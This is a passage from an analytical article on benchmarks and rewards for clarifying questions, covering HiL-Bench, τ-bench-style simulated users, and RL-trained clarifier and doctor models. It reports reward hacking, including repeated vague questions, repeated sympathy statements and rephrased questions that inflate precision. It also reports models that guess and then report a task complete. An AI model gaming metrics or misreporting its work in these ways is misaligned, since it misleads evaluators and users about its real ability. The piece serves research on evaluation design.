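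If each relevant question resolves a different blocker, the formula becomes simpler. For *h* resolved blockers out of *k*, and *n* questions in total,

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2h}{n + k}$$

Each wasted question lowers a model's score by less than the one before it. A model that resolves four of five blockers with four questions scores 0.89. Its first wasted question lowers the score by 0.09, to 0.80, while its 46th lowers it by only about 0.003.

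By the same formula, another question raises the expected score if its chance of resolving a new blocker is more than half the current Ask-F1. A model with an Ask-F1 of 0.5 therefore benefits, on average, from any question with a better than one-in-four chance. This threshold is fairly lenient, which is reasonable because a model that leaves one blocker unresolved will almost certainly fail the task.

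### Silence was more common than spam

The table shows results for four leading models from early 2026. A task counts as completed if at least one of three attempts succeeded. All figures are percentages except the number of questions.

| Model | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Questions per task | Completed by asking | Completed with all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | | |
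| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 4.5 | 39.3 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2 | 35.6 | 44.5 | 6.6 | 35.3 | 88.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7 | 54.3 | 32.1 | 1.7 | 17.3 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14.0 | 55.3 | 22.3 | 1.0 | 5.3 | 86.0 |
| **Software tasks** | | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6 | 26.3 | 29.9 | 4.7 | 9.4 | 69.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2 | 47.5 | 41.1 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0 | 52.3 | 35.6 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 67.3 |
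| GPT-5.3-Codex | 23.5 | 56.5 | 33.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 67.3 |

Completion fell much further than recall might suggest, because a model needs every answer to finish a task. If it has an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers, it resolves all four in 14% of attempts.

No model came close to asking 50 questions. The two GPT models asked one or two questions per task, although the average task had nearly four blockers. Trinh and colleagues found that the GPT models usually acted on wrong assumptions without noticing a gap. Claude Opus 4.6 more often noticed that something was wrong and then submitted an answer anyway. The penalty for spam is therefore meant to prevent a fault that these models rarely had, though it could matter more once developers train models to ask questions.

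Gemini's results on the database tasks show the effect of the penalty. It resolved almost as many blockers as Claude but asked two more questions per task, and its Ask-F1 was 13 points lower. In Scale's announcement of *HiL-Bench*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) write that Gemini's questions were usually too broad. Precision alone cannot confirm this, because a specific question about something that is not a blocker lowers it just as much as a broad one. The wasted questions had little visible effect on the work, as Gemini's task completion rate was only 4 percentage points lower than Claude's.

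### Asking again about an answered blocker

The formula for precision counts every question about a blocker as relevant, even if the tool has already answered it. A model can therefore raise its precision by rephrasing questions that worked.

Suppose a model asks 16 questions, and four of them resolve four of the five blockers. Its precision is 4/16, its recall is 0.8 and its Ask-F1 is 0.38. If it then asks each successful question four more times in different words, its precision rises to 20/32 and its Ask-F1 to 0.70, although it has learned nothing new and has doubled the number of interruptions.

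Repeated questions have a limited effect on Ask-F1 because they cannot raise recall. The model's score stays below what it would get with perfect precision, no matter how many repeats it asks. That limit is 0.89 for a recall of 0.8 and 0.33 for a recall of 0.2. Repeated questions also do not help the model complete the task.

The paper's appendix has rules for questions that are too broad, partly overlap with a blocker or cover several blockers, but none for repeated questions. We can check from the published averages whether repeats inflated the scores. Claude Opus 4.6 asked an average of 4.5 questions per database task, and 54.3% of them, or 2.44, were relevant. It resolved 61.2% of the 3.99 blockers in an average database task, which is also 2.44. The numbers of relevant questions and resolved blockers match, within rounding, for all four models on both kinds of task. Repeats therefore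 did not noticeably inflate the published scores, either because the models almost never returned to a blocker they had resolved or because the scoring software excludes repeats from the relevant questions even though the formula includes them.

If the software does follow the formula, a developer could exploit it by instructing a model to confirm every answer several times. Designers could prevent this by calculating precision as the number of resolved blockers, rather than relevant questions, divided by the number of questions asked. The model with 16 repeats would then have a precision of 4/32 and an Ask-F1 of 0.22. The change would also penalize a model for checking an answer it had not understood, but this should rarely be necessary because HiL-Bench's answers are exact values or instructions.

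A model may also be able to raise its precision by bundling several questions into one message. Suppose it suspects five gaps, each with a one-in-four chance of being a blocker. If it asks about them separately, its expected precision is 25%. If it lists all five in one message, there is a 76% chance that at least one is a blocker. The tool would return only one answer, but the whole message would then count as one relevant question, unless the judge rejected the list as too broad.

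### Training on a reward that penalizes repeats

Trinh and colleagues also trained a model to ask better questions. The model earned a reward of 0.3 for each question that found a new blocker and lost 0.1 for each one that was irrelevant or asked about a blocker already resolved. At the end, it also earned a reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. They did not use Ask-F1 as the reward because it gives a model little guidance on individual questions.

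The table compares this reward with Ask-F1 for models that all resolve four of five blockers.

| Questions asked | Ask-F1 as printed | Ask-F1 if repeats count as wasted | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 relevant | 0.89 | 0.89 | 2.0 |
| 4 relevant, 12 irrelevant | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.8 |
| 4 relevant, 12 irrelevant, 16 repeats | 0.70 | 0.22 | −0.8 |
| 4 relevant, 46 irrelevant | 0.15 | 0.15 | −2.6 |

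The training reward and the printed metric thus treat repeats in opposite ways. The reward also applies the same penalty to every wasted question, whether it is the first or the 46th.

A model that never asks gets a reward of zero. Trinh and colleagues withhold the final reward from a model that finds no blockers, to keep it from learning to stay silent. This condition changes nothing, since the share of blockers found would be zero anyway. The incentive to ask comes from the 0.3 reward for each successful question and the larger final reward for finding more blockers. In a task with five blockers, asking raises the expected reward only if the question has more than a one-in-six chance of hitting a new one, so a model whose questions succeed less often would do better by staying silent.

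Training made the model ask better questions and complete more tasks. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small model, on 120 database tasks and, in a separate run, on 120 software tasks, then tested it on 30 others of each kind. On database tasks, its Ask-F1 rose from 18% to 46% and its completion rate from 11% to 24%. On software tasks, Ask-F1 rose from 4% to 21% and completion from 1% to 7%. Because the test sets were so small, the gains in completion amount to only about four database tasks and two software tasks.

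The improvement partly carried over between the two kinds of task. The model reached an Ask-F1 of about 30% on database tasks after training only on software tasks, and about 12% on software tasks after training only on database tasks. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve alone. It may also have learned which wording the judge accepts, since the same judge answered questions in both settings. The higher completion rates suggest that its questions also became more useful, because the model needed the answers to finish the tasks. Repeated questions probably don't explain the higher Ask-F1, because the reward penalized them.

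### Telling an agent that it must ask

Instructions can also change how often a model asks questions. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks on commercial coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. With their default instructions, these agents rarely asked anything, partly because the software around the models discouraged questions once work had begun.

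The researchers then told the agents that they "MUST ask" or they would fail, and that they should not infer answers from the existing code. Codex went from 0.5 to 4.7 questions per attempt, and its completion rate rose from 7.3% to 53.3%. Claude Code asked only 0.9 more questions per attempt and completed 12% of the tasks. It responded better to a version of the instructions that mainly banned inference from the code.

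Codex's gain was probably real, because it asked about only one question per blocker and finished many more tasks. GPT-5.5 evidently could ask useful questions but seldom did by default. A low score on HiL-Bench may therefore reflect a model's instructions as much as its judgment, and a developer can raise the score considerably by changing a few lines of those instructions. Even with the best instructions the researchers found, every agent did much worse than when it was given all the answers.

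### Newer models and a second benchmark

In later tests that Trinh and colleagues added to the paper, GPT-5.5 had the highest Ask-F1 over both kinds of task, at 53%. Models have since become much better at completing the tasks. By December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, with 79.7%. Claude Fable 5.2 had 77.3% and GPT-6 Astra 65.3%, compared with 38.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures appear to be completion rates over both kinds of task, and they are not directly comparable with the paper's, in which Claude Opus 4.6 had 24%.

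A model should have to resolve most of the blockers to complete over three quarters of the tasks. But the completion figures do not include the number of questions it wasted, so ranking models by completion alone brings back the incentive to spam questions. This reading of the figures also assumes that models cannot succeed without asking, which Trinh and colleagues checked on older models. A newer model may guess better or have seen some of the 200 public tasks in training. Running the new models without the ask_human tool would show how much this matters.

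*FDE-Bench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses Ask-F1 to test newer models on 49 business projects, such as rearranging stock in a warehouse. A simulated customer answers questions for up to 30 rounds, and models can ask any number of questions in each round. GPT-6 Astra's questions covered about 84% of the missing requirements, but only 37% of its questions were relevant. Across 14 combinations of seven models and two agent programs, recall (the share of missing requirements covered) ranged from 45% to 85%, while precision (the share of questions that were relevant) ranged only from 31% to 40%. The models therefore differed mainly in how many requirements they covered, and most of the questions from every model were unnecessary by this measure.

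Li and colleagues split each message into separate questions before scoring it, so a list of five guesses counts as five questions. A model therefore can't lower its question count by bundling, but their precision formula still counts every question that matches a requirement, including repeats. The count of redundant questions they report includes only those that match no requirement, so a model could ask about the same requirement ten times without raising that count.

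Their definition of recall may also favor vague questions. Five language models judge whether answering a question *would* reveal a requirement, regardless of what the customer replied. Under a literal reading of this definition, "What other rules should I follow?" would cover every requirement and count as a single relevant question, for a perfect Ask-F1. The judges may be stricter in practice. They agreed with two human experts on about 94% of a sample of coverage decisions, but this agreement would not reveal the problem if the experts applied the same definition. Adding broad questions to the sample would show whether the judges accept them.

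## Simulated customers who volunteer too much

A simulated user who volunteers too much can raise the tested model's score even if the model does nothing to exploit it. If a customer's first message gives the order number, the preferred refund and a second choice, the model has little left to ask. SPBench found that simulated patients volunteer more than actors do, but it did not measure how this affects a doctor's score. Researchers have come closer to measuring the effect in customer service tests by replacing the simulated customers with people.

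### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests a model as a customer service agent for an online shop or an airline. The agent gets a policy document and tools that read and change the company's database. Another language model, originally GPT-4, plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent cannot see.

One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know how much each would save. The agent succeeds if it returns the bottle, refunds the right card, changes nothing else in the database and tells her both amounts.

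Over-disclosure can raise the score only by helping the agent reach the right outcome, because the score does not depend on how many questions the agent asks or how many facts it obtains. But the program that checks the result accepts only one final database state, so Yao and colleagues wrote instructions that settle the relevant choices in advance. This gives the simulated customer a lot to disclose, whereas a real customer might not think about a second choice until the agent asks.

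The customer model reads the whole instruction before it writes its first message. Developers train language models to give complete, helpful answers, which is probably why a simulated customer tends to give so much information early. A person has to type every word, so they have a reason to keep messages short.

### The same tasks with people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested how much the simulated customer matters. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three conversations per task. Each participant read the instruction next to the chat window and dealt with the same agent, GPT-5.2. The researchers then ran the tasks with 31 different language models as the customer. People and simulators therefore started with the same facts but passed them on differently.

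People wrote much shorter messages. About 29% of their messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Zhou and colleagues also counted strings that looked like identifiers, such as email addresses and order numbers. People averaged 2.6 per message, and UserLM-8B, a model trained specifically to imitate users, averaged 4.8.

On 50 of the tasks, people wrote 32% of their words in their first two messages, compared with 43% for GPT-5-mini. This difference partly reflects conversation length, because a customer's first two messages usually contain a larger share of their words when they send three messages than when they send eight.

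In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, a participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". The agent failed to find the account and asked again. The participant later answered "I am not sure" when asked which order it was, and the conversation took eight customer messages. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the same name and ZIP code in a full sentence and said it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three messages, the last of which confirmed the item, the order and a refund through PayPal. Both customers identified themselves only when asked, so the simulator's advantage here came at least partly from clearer wording and the agent finding the account on the first attempt.

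The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models as the customer, reaching 77.8% with the most favorable one. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". The 14-point difference is too large to be chance alone, but it compares people with the most favorable of many simulators, so the typical difference is smaller.

### How much of the gap is over-disclosure

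The agent succeeded less often with UserLM-8B than with people, even though UserLM-8B was among the customers that volunteered the most facts. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the model's trouble following the instruction. Volunteering facts is not enough to raise the score, because extra details don't help the agent when the customer pursues the wrong goal.

Among the other simulators too, how closely a simulator matched people in disclosure was only loosely related to how closely it matched them in agent success. Zhou and colleagues scored each simulator's similarity to people in disclosure, using the two measures above and message length. They also sorted the tasks into five difficulty levels, compared the agent's success with the simulator and with people at each level, and averaged the differences. Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to people in disclosure, with 88.9 out of 100, but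 its average difference in success was 11.1 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 71.2 for disclosure, yet its average difference was 8.1 points, the same as the difference between separate groups of people.

Zhou and colleagues then tried to fix GPT-5-mini with a new prompt, in which they told the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors.

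| 50 tasks | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Average difference from people in agent success | – | 18 points | 29 points |

The simulated customer's disclosure and politeness moved closer to people's, but the agent's success moved further from its success with people. The success measure gives only the size of that gap, not its direction, so the new customer may have been too difficult instead of too easy. Because the prompt changed several habits at once, the experiment does not show the effect of slower disclosure alone.

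Human and simulated customers also differ in how patient they are with mistakes. In an airline task, the agent looked up the wrong reservation. A human participant replied "Wrong reservation" and repeated it, while GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologized and told the agent to add three bags to a reservation the agent had just said was for a different trip. Such tolerance can make an agent fail. Yao and colleagues describe a simulated customer that accepted the lamp the agent recommended without checking whether it had the right features.

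The scoring may also widen the gap. In 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures, the participant thought the agent had succeeded. Some participants may have forgotten a preference and accepted an outcome that their instructions ruled out, in which case the agent would fail for doing what the customer agreed to. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to discard conversations in which participants played the role badly, but it may have missed small mistakes.

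A cleaner test would keep the customer model, its tone and its patience the same and change only the disclosure rule. *The Dialogue That Heals* came close by limiting the number of facts per reply, which lowered diagnostic accuracy by less than one point. That result comes from one doctor model in a medical test, so it may not carry over to customer service.

### Changing only the customer model

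In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed the customer model. The agent succeeded on 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The difference of almost 9 points is approximate because each figure is an average of three runs, but it is more than twice GPT-4o's 3.5-point lead over GPT-4 Turbo on the retail tasks in the original τ-bench results. A developer could therefore raise an agent's score more by choosing a favorable customer model than by improving the agent.

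The researchers could not tell whether Sonnet 4.5 was a more capable customer or had seen τ-bench in training. The comparison also does not distinguish over-disclosure from clearer writing or closer attention to the instruction.

They also had people play the customer on 18 retail tasks. The agent had already attempted each task five times with GPT-4o as the customer, and they chose three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. Its average success rate with the simulator was therefore 50% by design. With participants in the United States, it was 45.2%. This gap is much smaller than the largest one in Zhou and colleagues' study, and the agent did not always do better with the simulator. On tasks that it had completed in three of five attempts with the simulator, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. On tasks that it had never completed with the simulator, it succeeded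 30.8% of the time with people. Chance probably explains part of the second result, because an agent can fail five times in a row on a task that it sometimes completes.

The score also depended on which people played the customer, so there is no single human score that a simulator should reproduce. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English, although both groups worked from the same pool of instructions. That difference is larger than the one between the customer models.

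### Simulated users of medical chatbots

Medical chatbots show the same problem, except that the person who has the facts also needs the right answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical situations. Participants had to name a relevant condition and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group could use any other source. The researchers later repeated the experiment with a language model in the participant's place.

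| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots with the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with a chatbot | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with a chatbot | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The simulated users did much better than people. How often they chose the right action in a situation only slightly helped predict how often people would, and their success at naming conditions didn't help predict people's success at all.

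In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues examined, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the person never mentioned further symptoms. The chatbots named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 94.9% when given the full description. Missing facts could account for at most that 26-point gap. People lost at least another 34 points after the chatbot had answered, because their final answers often left out the condition it had correctly suggested. A simulated user may do better at both stages, since it can describe symptoms fully and read the reply carefully.

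### Whether the ranking changes

Simulated customers who volunteer too much do less damage if they raise every model's score equally. Neither study of τ-bench shows whether they do, because each had people talk to only one agent. In principle, the extra information should help models that ask poor questions the most, since models that ask good questions would have obtained the facts anyway.

One agent might obtain 90% of the facts it needs by asking, and another 50%. If the customer volunteers 80% of the facts at the start and the agents obtain the same shares of the rest, they end up with 98% and 90%, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 8. A vague question gains an agent little with such a customer, but the test also barely measures how well agents ask.

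### Customers with less to tell

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) made the simulated customer more reliable by moving facts out of its instructions. In a new set of telecom tasks, the customer has a simulated phone with 30 functions, such as checking the signal or turning off airplane mode. In one task, airplane mode is on and the SIM card is loose, but the customer is told only that the phone shows "No Service" and so can't volunteer the cause.

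The prompt instructs the customer to use the phone only when the agent asks, to disclose information gradually, and to guard against bundling by refusing to perform several actions at once. In a published conversation, the agent asked about airplane mode and the signal. The phone returned ten values, including one that showed an invalid SIM card, but the customer reported only what the agent had asked about, so the agent had to ask about the SIM card separately.

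Barres and colleagues had annotators look for mistakes by the simulated customer, such as breaking the prompt's rules, misusing the phone or replying unnaturally.

| Tasks | Conversations checked | With any customer error | With an error that made success impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

These figures cover every kind of error, so they don't show how much over-disclosure fell. The telecom tasks also differ from the older ones in subject and structure. Running the same retail tasks with and without a constrained customer would show how much the constraint contributes, but Barres and colleagues had not yet applied their method to the retail and airline tasks.

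Some telecom customers also had a described personality. One was a retired librarian who was anxious about technology and shared information only when asked. Agents did worse with her than with a patient office administrator, but they did about as badly or worse with customers who had no described personality, so her reticence alone does not explain the scores.

Newer tests give the customer a narrower role. In *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026), an agent handles requests across services such as email, calendars and online payments. Some requests lack a detail that only the user knows, such as the new time for a family dinner. The simulated user, played by Gemini 3.5 Flash, answers direct questions from a short list of hidden facts and declines everything else. Human reviewers found no violation of its rules in 97 of 100 conversations. That record is much better than in τ²-bench,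 though a simulator that only answers questions has fewer ways to make mistakes.

With this user, agents that don't ask rarely succeed. In 29.5% of the attempts at one group of these tasks, the agent finished without a reply from the user. Only 4.7% of those attempts succeeded, compared with 50.5% of those in which the user replied. The share of attempts with a reply ranged from 47.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 96.2% for GPT-6 Astra. A customer who volunteered the missing detail would have hidden this difference.

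An agent can also get a fact without asking for it, because the rules let the simulated user correct a wrong value if the agent can still change what it has done. For example, an agent that announces a dinner at seven may learn that the user wanted eight. Yang and colleagues reviewed 30 first messages from Claude Fable 5 and found that 22 asked for the missing information. In some of the others, the model guessed and reported that the task was complete. Most tasks have only one or two hidden facts, so one correction could supply everything the agent needs.

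*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) hides part of what the agent needs in the customer's history. Its 56 simulated customers have over 2,000 preferences, which the agent must infer from past conversations, orders and searches. Some tasks also depend on a circumstance that the history does not reveal, so the agent has to notice the gap and either ask the customer, played by GPT-4.1, or search for the answer. Claude models averaged 46.0% on the ordinary tasks and 27.4% on tasks with such a gap, and DeepSeek and GLM models showed similar drops. The drop may include failures to search or to use the preference correctly, so it does not measure asking alone.

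### Reporting several customers

Seshadri and colleagues recommend reporting results for several customer models, which would reveal an agent that does well with only one of them. This need not be expensive, since one run through all of τ²-bench's tasks with GPT-4.1 as both agent and customer cost about $40 in 2025.

However, agreement between simulators is weak evidence if they share the same fault. Most of the general-purpose models in Zhou and colleagues' study made the agent look better than human users did, so averaging their results would preserve the bias. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest using simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. Testing several agents on that smaller set would also show whether their ranking stays the same with human users.

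## Models that learn to be vague during training

A simulated customer who volunteers too much information makes a model look better than it is. If a developer also uses that customer to train a model, the model can learn to ask the questions that the customer answers too generously. In the reinforcement learning described here, the model tries several responses to the same situation, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely.

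The clearest case of a model learning to ask vague questions comes from *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026). They added a second model, called the clarifier, to the customer service test τ-bench. They used Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, for this role. The customer starts with an incomplete request. Each time the customer service agent uses a tool, the clarifier reads the conversation and either stays silent or asks the customer one question.

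### A reward for making the goal easier to predict

The reward measures how much the customer's answer helps a model predict what the customer really wants. In one example, Olivia Lopez wants to exchange black sneakers in size 6 for gray leather ones in size 10 and pay with a particular gift card. The training program has this goal in writing. It feeds the text to the clarifier one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and records how probable the clarifier considered each token. It does this once with the conversation so far and once with the new question and answer added. The reward is the difference:

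$$R = \frac{1}{L}\Big[\log P(G \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G \mid x)\Big]$$

*G* is the customer's goal, *L* is its length in tokens, *x* is the conversation so far, *Q* is the question and *A* is the answer. The reward is the average increase in the log probability of each token of the goal. If the clarifier asks no question, the log probabilities don't change, so the reward is zero.

Deng and colleagues compare two questions from the sneaker conversation. The first asked Olivia to confirm that she still wanted the gray leather pair in size 10, which she had already said. The average log probability of the goal's tokens fell slightly, from −3.26 to −3.32, for a reward of −0.05. The second asked how she wanted to pay. Her answer included the gift card number, and the average rose to −2.62, for a reward of 0.65. This means each token of the goal became about 1.9 times as probable on average.

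### Why "Anything else?" earned so much

Almost all of the gain comes from the answer, so any question that gets the customer to say something new earns a high reward. In preliminary experiments, Deng and colleagues told a cooperative customer to reveal information gradually but did not require it to wait for a specific question. When the clarifier asked, "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?", the customer tended to reveal the next part of its goal.

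Under the rewards from the sneaker example, a vague question can score higher than a good one. Suppose "Anything else?" always gets a new fact, worth 0.65, while a specific question gets one half the time and otherwise gets a repetition, worth −0.05. The specific question then averages 0.30. Training samples eight responses to the same conversation and strengthens those that score above the group's average, so it would favor the vague question. The reward also doesn't penalize using a turn, so the clarifier can ask the same thing again after the next tool call, when the customer has another fact ready.

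During training, the clarifier quickly settled on repeating generic questions. It earned high rewards, but Deng and colleagues write that it failed in more complex situations and produced unnatural, circular conversations. They give no figures for this version, such as the share of its questions that were generic or the number of tasks the agent completed with its help, so it's unclear how much harm the shortcut did.

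It also exposes a weakness in the common rule that simulated users should reveal information gradually. The patients in *PatientSim* and the telecom customers in τ²-bench have this instruction too. The rule stops the model from getting everything with one vague question, but unless the user also refuses vague questions, the model has a reason to keep asking them.

### The strict user

Deng and colleagues then trained the clarifier with a stricter user, which reveals details of the task only in reply to specific, relevant questions. If the clarifier asks "Anything else?", the user says "No, that's all," "Just do what I asked" or "Could you be more specific?" If the clarifier sends placeholder text instead of a question, the user replies, "Who are you talking to?" This last rule suggests that the small model sometimes copied the template in its instructions.

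With this user, a vague question adds no facts to the conversation, so its reward should be about as low as the reward for the needless confirmation. Silence gets a reward of exactly zero. A specific question gets 0.65 if it succeeds and −0.05 if it fails, so it is still better than silence on average if it has more than a 7% chance of succeeding.

The reply "No, that's all" can be as misleading as the denials in *DIPSY*, but it does less harm here because the training program uses it only to score the question. A more serious risk is that the strict user, like SDBench's Gatekeeper, can see everything it has to withhold. Its instructions also let it answer a vague question if the information is directly relevant to the current step.

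### What the trained clarifier achieved

The table shows how often, in percent, an agent based on Qwen3-8B completed its task with each clarifier. The clarifiers had trained only on retail tasks, so the airline tasks test whether the skill carries over.

| Clarifier | Retail | Airline | Average | Clarifying turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5 | 13.3 | 14.9 | 4.2 |
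| Trained on a language model's ratings of its questions | 18.3 | 8.0 | 13.2 | 2.9 |
| Trained on the first term of the reward only | 15.6 | 10.0 | 12.8 | 2.4 |
| Trained on the full reward | 18.3 | 17.3 | 17.8 | 1.3 |
| None, but the customer explains everything at the start | 20 | 16 | 18 | 0 |

Training on the full reward made the clarifier ask less than a third as many questions as before, and the agent completed more tasks. However, it completed only about two more of the 115 retail tasks and one or two more of the 50 airline tasks than it did without a clarifier.

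The same clarifier also helped larger agents. Across five agent models, the average success rate rose from 23.6% without a clarifier to 27.3% with it. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained the most, from 33.3% to 39.7%. An untrained Qwen3-8B clarifier raised DeepSeek-V3.2 almost as much, to 39.6%, but it used 2.7 clarifying turns per task, compared with 0.7 for the trained one.

For the fourth row, Deng and colleagues removed the second term of the reward, the log probability of the goal before the question, and average success fell by five points. According to the published formulas, removing this term should not have changed what the model learned, because the term is the same for all eight responses to a given conversation and cancels out when training compares each response with the group's average. The drop may come from a difference in how the researchers scored silence, or from chance.

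Deng and colleagues used the cooperative customer again for the test, so a clarifier that asked only "Anything else?" could still have collected the hidden facts. The trained clarifier probably made little use of this loophole, because it had trained with a user that refused vague questions and it seldom asked anything.

The test might not have caught a clarifier that had learned to ask vague questions. In the last row of the table, the customer explained everything at the start, but the agent still completed only 18% of the tasks, almost the same as with the trained clarifier. Most failures therefore had causes other than missing facts, and a clarifier that extracted everything with vague questions might have scored about as well as one that asked precise questions. Testing both versions with the strict user and a stronger agent would show the difference.

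### Points for every answered question

Researchers who train doctor models face the same problem, and some use much simpler rewards. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model called DoctorAgent-RL to interview a simulated patient. The doctor gains 1 point for each question that the patient answers normally and loses 2 points for each one that the patient refuses to answer. If the chance of an answer is *p*, a question earns on average

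$$p - 2(1 - p) = 3p - 2$$

This is positive only if *p* is above two thirds, a much higher threshold than the one-in-six chance in HiL-Bench's training reward or the 7% in the sneaker example. But this reward requires only an answer, while those two depend on finding something new. A question that settles the diagnosis and a question about the patient's favorite food both earn 1 point if the patient answers them.

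Only the patient's refusals can therefore discourage bad questions, but the paper's main text does not define when the patient should refuse. If the patient always answered "Anything else?", that question would earn 1 point every time, while a specific question with a 90% chance of an answer would earn 0.7 on average. If the patient always refused it, the doctor would lose 2 points each time and should soon stop asking. The same applies to repeated questions, which Feng and colleagues also want to discourage.

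The points for questions are large compared with the rest of the reward. The doctor can earn up to 10 points for its diagnosis and advice, depending on how many words they share with the reference answer. It loses 2 points for a badly formatted question and 5 for failing to give a diagnosis in time. Each training conversation has a random limit of 2 to 10 turns. With ten turns, the doctor could ask nine questions before its diagnosis and earn 9 points for them, almost as many as for a perfect diagnosis and perfect advice.

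DoctorAgent-RL does not seem to have learned just to ask as many questions as possible. Before the reinforcement learning, Feng and colleagues trained the model to imitate 1,000 consultations. That version asked more questions than the final one, and its average score for diagnosis and advice was 6.5% lower. People who rated 100 consultations without knowing which model had conducted them also gave DoctorAgent-RL the highest marks for question quality and information coverage. Feng and colleagues did not train a version without the points for answered questions, so the separate effect of those points is unknown.

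### Repeated sympathy

A reward can also come from a judge that rates each message, in which case the model can exploit the judge's preferences instead of the patient's openness. *DOCTOR-R1* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from training a doctor model based on Qwen3-8B. A second copy of Qwen3-8B rated each of the doctor's messages from −5 to 5 on eight qualities, including safety, medical accuracy, information gathering and empathy. Early in training, the doctor sometimes repeated empathetic statements that raised its empathy rating but added little information. The researchers noticed because they read about 50 high-scoring conversations a day.

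They responded by adjusting the weights and adding penalties. Safety, reasoning and accuracy each have a weight of 1.0, information gathering has a weight of 0.8, and empathy and humility each have a weight of 0.5. The weighted average gives a reward between −1 and 1. A negative rating for safety overrides the average and sets the reward to −1, while a negative rating for reasoning or accuracy sets it to −0.75.

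These rules limit what an empty but kind message can earn, though they don't reduce it to nothing. The eight weights add up to 6.2. If the judge gives such a message full marks for safety, empathy and humility and zero for everything else, its reward is

$$\frac{1.0 + 0.5 + 0.5}{6.2} \approx 0.32$$

That is about a third of the maximum, and no penalty applies because a rating of zero is not negative. The guard works better if the judge treats an uninformative message as bad reasoning.

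Lai and colleagues write that later reviews confirmed the guards were effective, but they don't count repeated statements before and after the guards were added. Their tests on MAQuE, the benchmark from *The Dialogue That Heals*, give indirect evidence. Training raised Doctor-R1's empathy score from 43 to 94 out of 100, its diagnostic accuracy from 49% to 60%, and its coverage from 34% to 39%. The model obtained slightly more information while learning to sound much kinder, so it did not end up offering sympathy instead of asking questions.

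On 40 cases, the correlation between the judge's rankings of the models and those of human experts was only about 0.24, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A judge whose rankings often differ from doctors' may leave other loopholes that no one has noticed.

Lai and colleagues also tested DoctorAgent-RL on MAQuE. The model's questions scored 75 out of 100 for relevance, compared with 87.5 for Doctor-R1 and 90 for GPT-4.1. One would expect a reward that gives equal credit for every answered question to produce a low relevance score, but the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 74, so the reward may not be the cause. The comparison also comes from the developers of a competing model.

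To keep simulated patients from disclosing everything at once, Lai and colleagues instructed them to wait for relevant questions and filtered the finished conversations. They discarded 13.8% because the patient had broken its instructions, for example by disclosing too much or getting stuck in a loop. But the filter could be lenient. In one conversation that passed, the patient had stomach cancer and instructions not to mention vomiting blood until the doctor asked about it specifically. When the doctor asked whether she had noticed blood in her stool, she replied that she had lost weight and had vomited blood several times. The researchers counted this as a success, although the doctor had asked about neither symptom.

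### Separate rewards for when and how to ask

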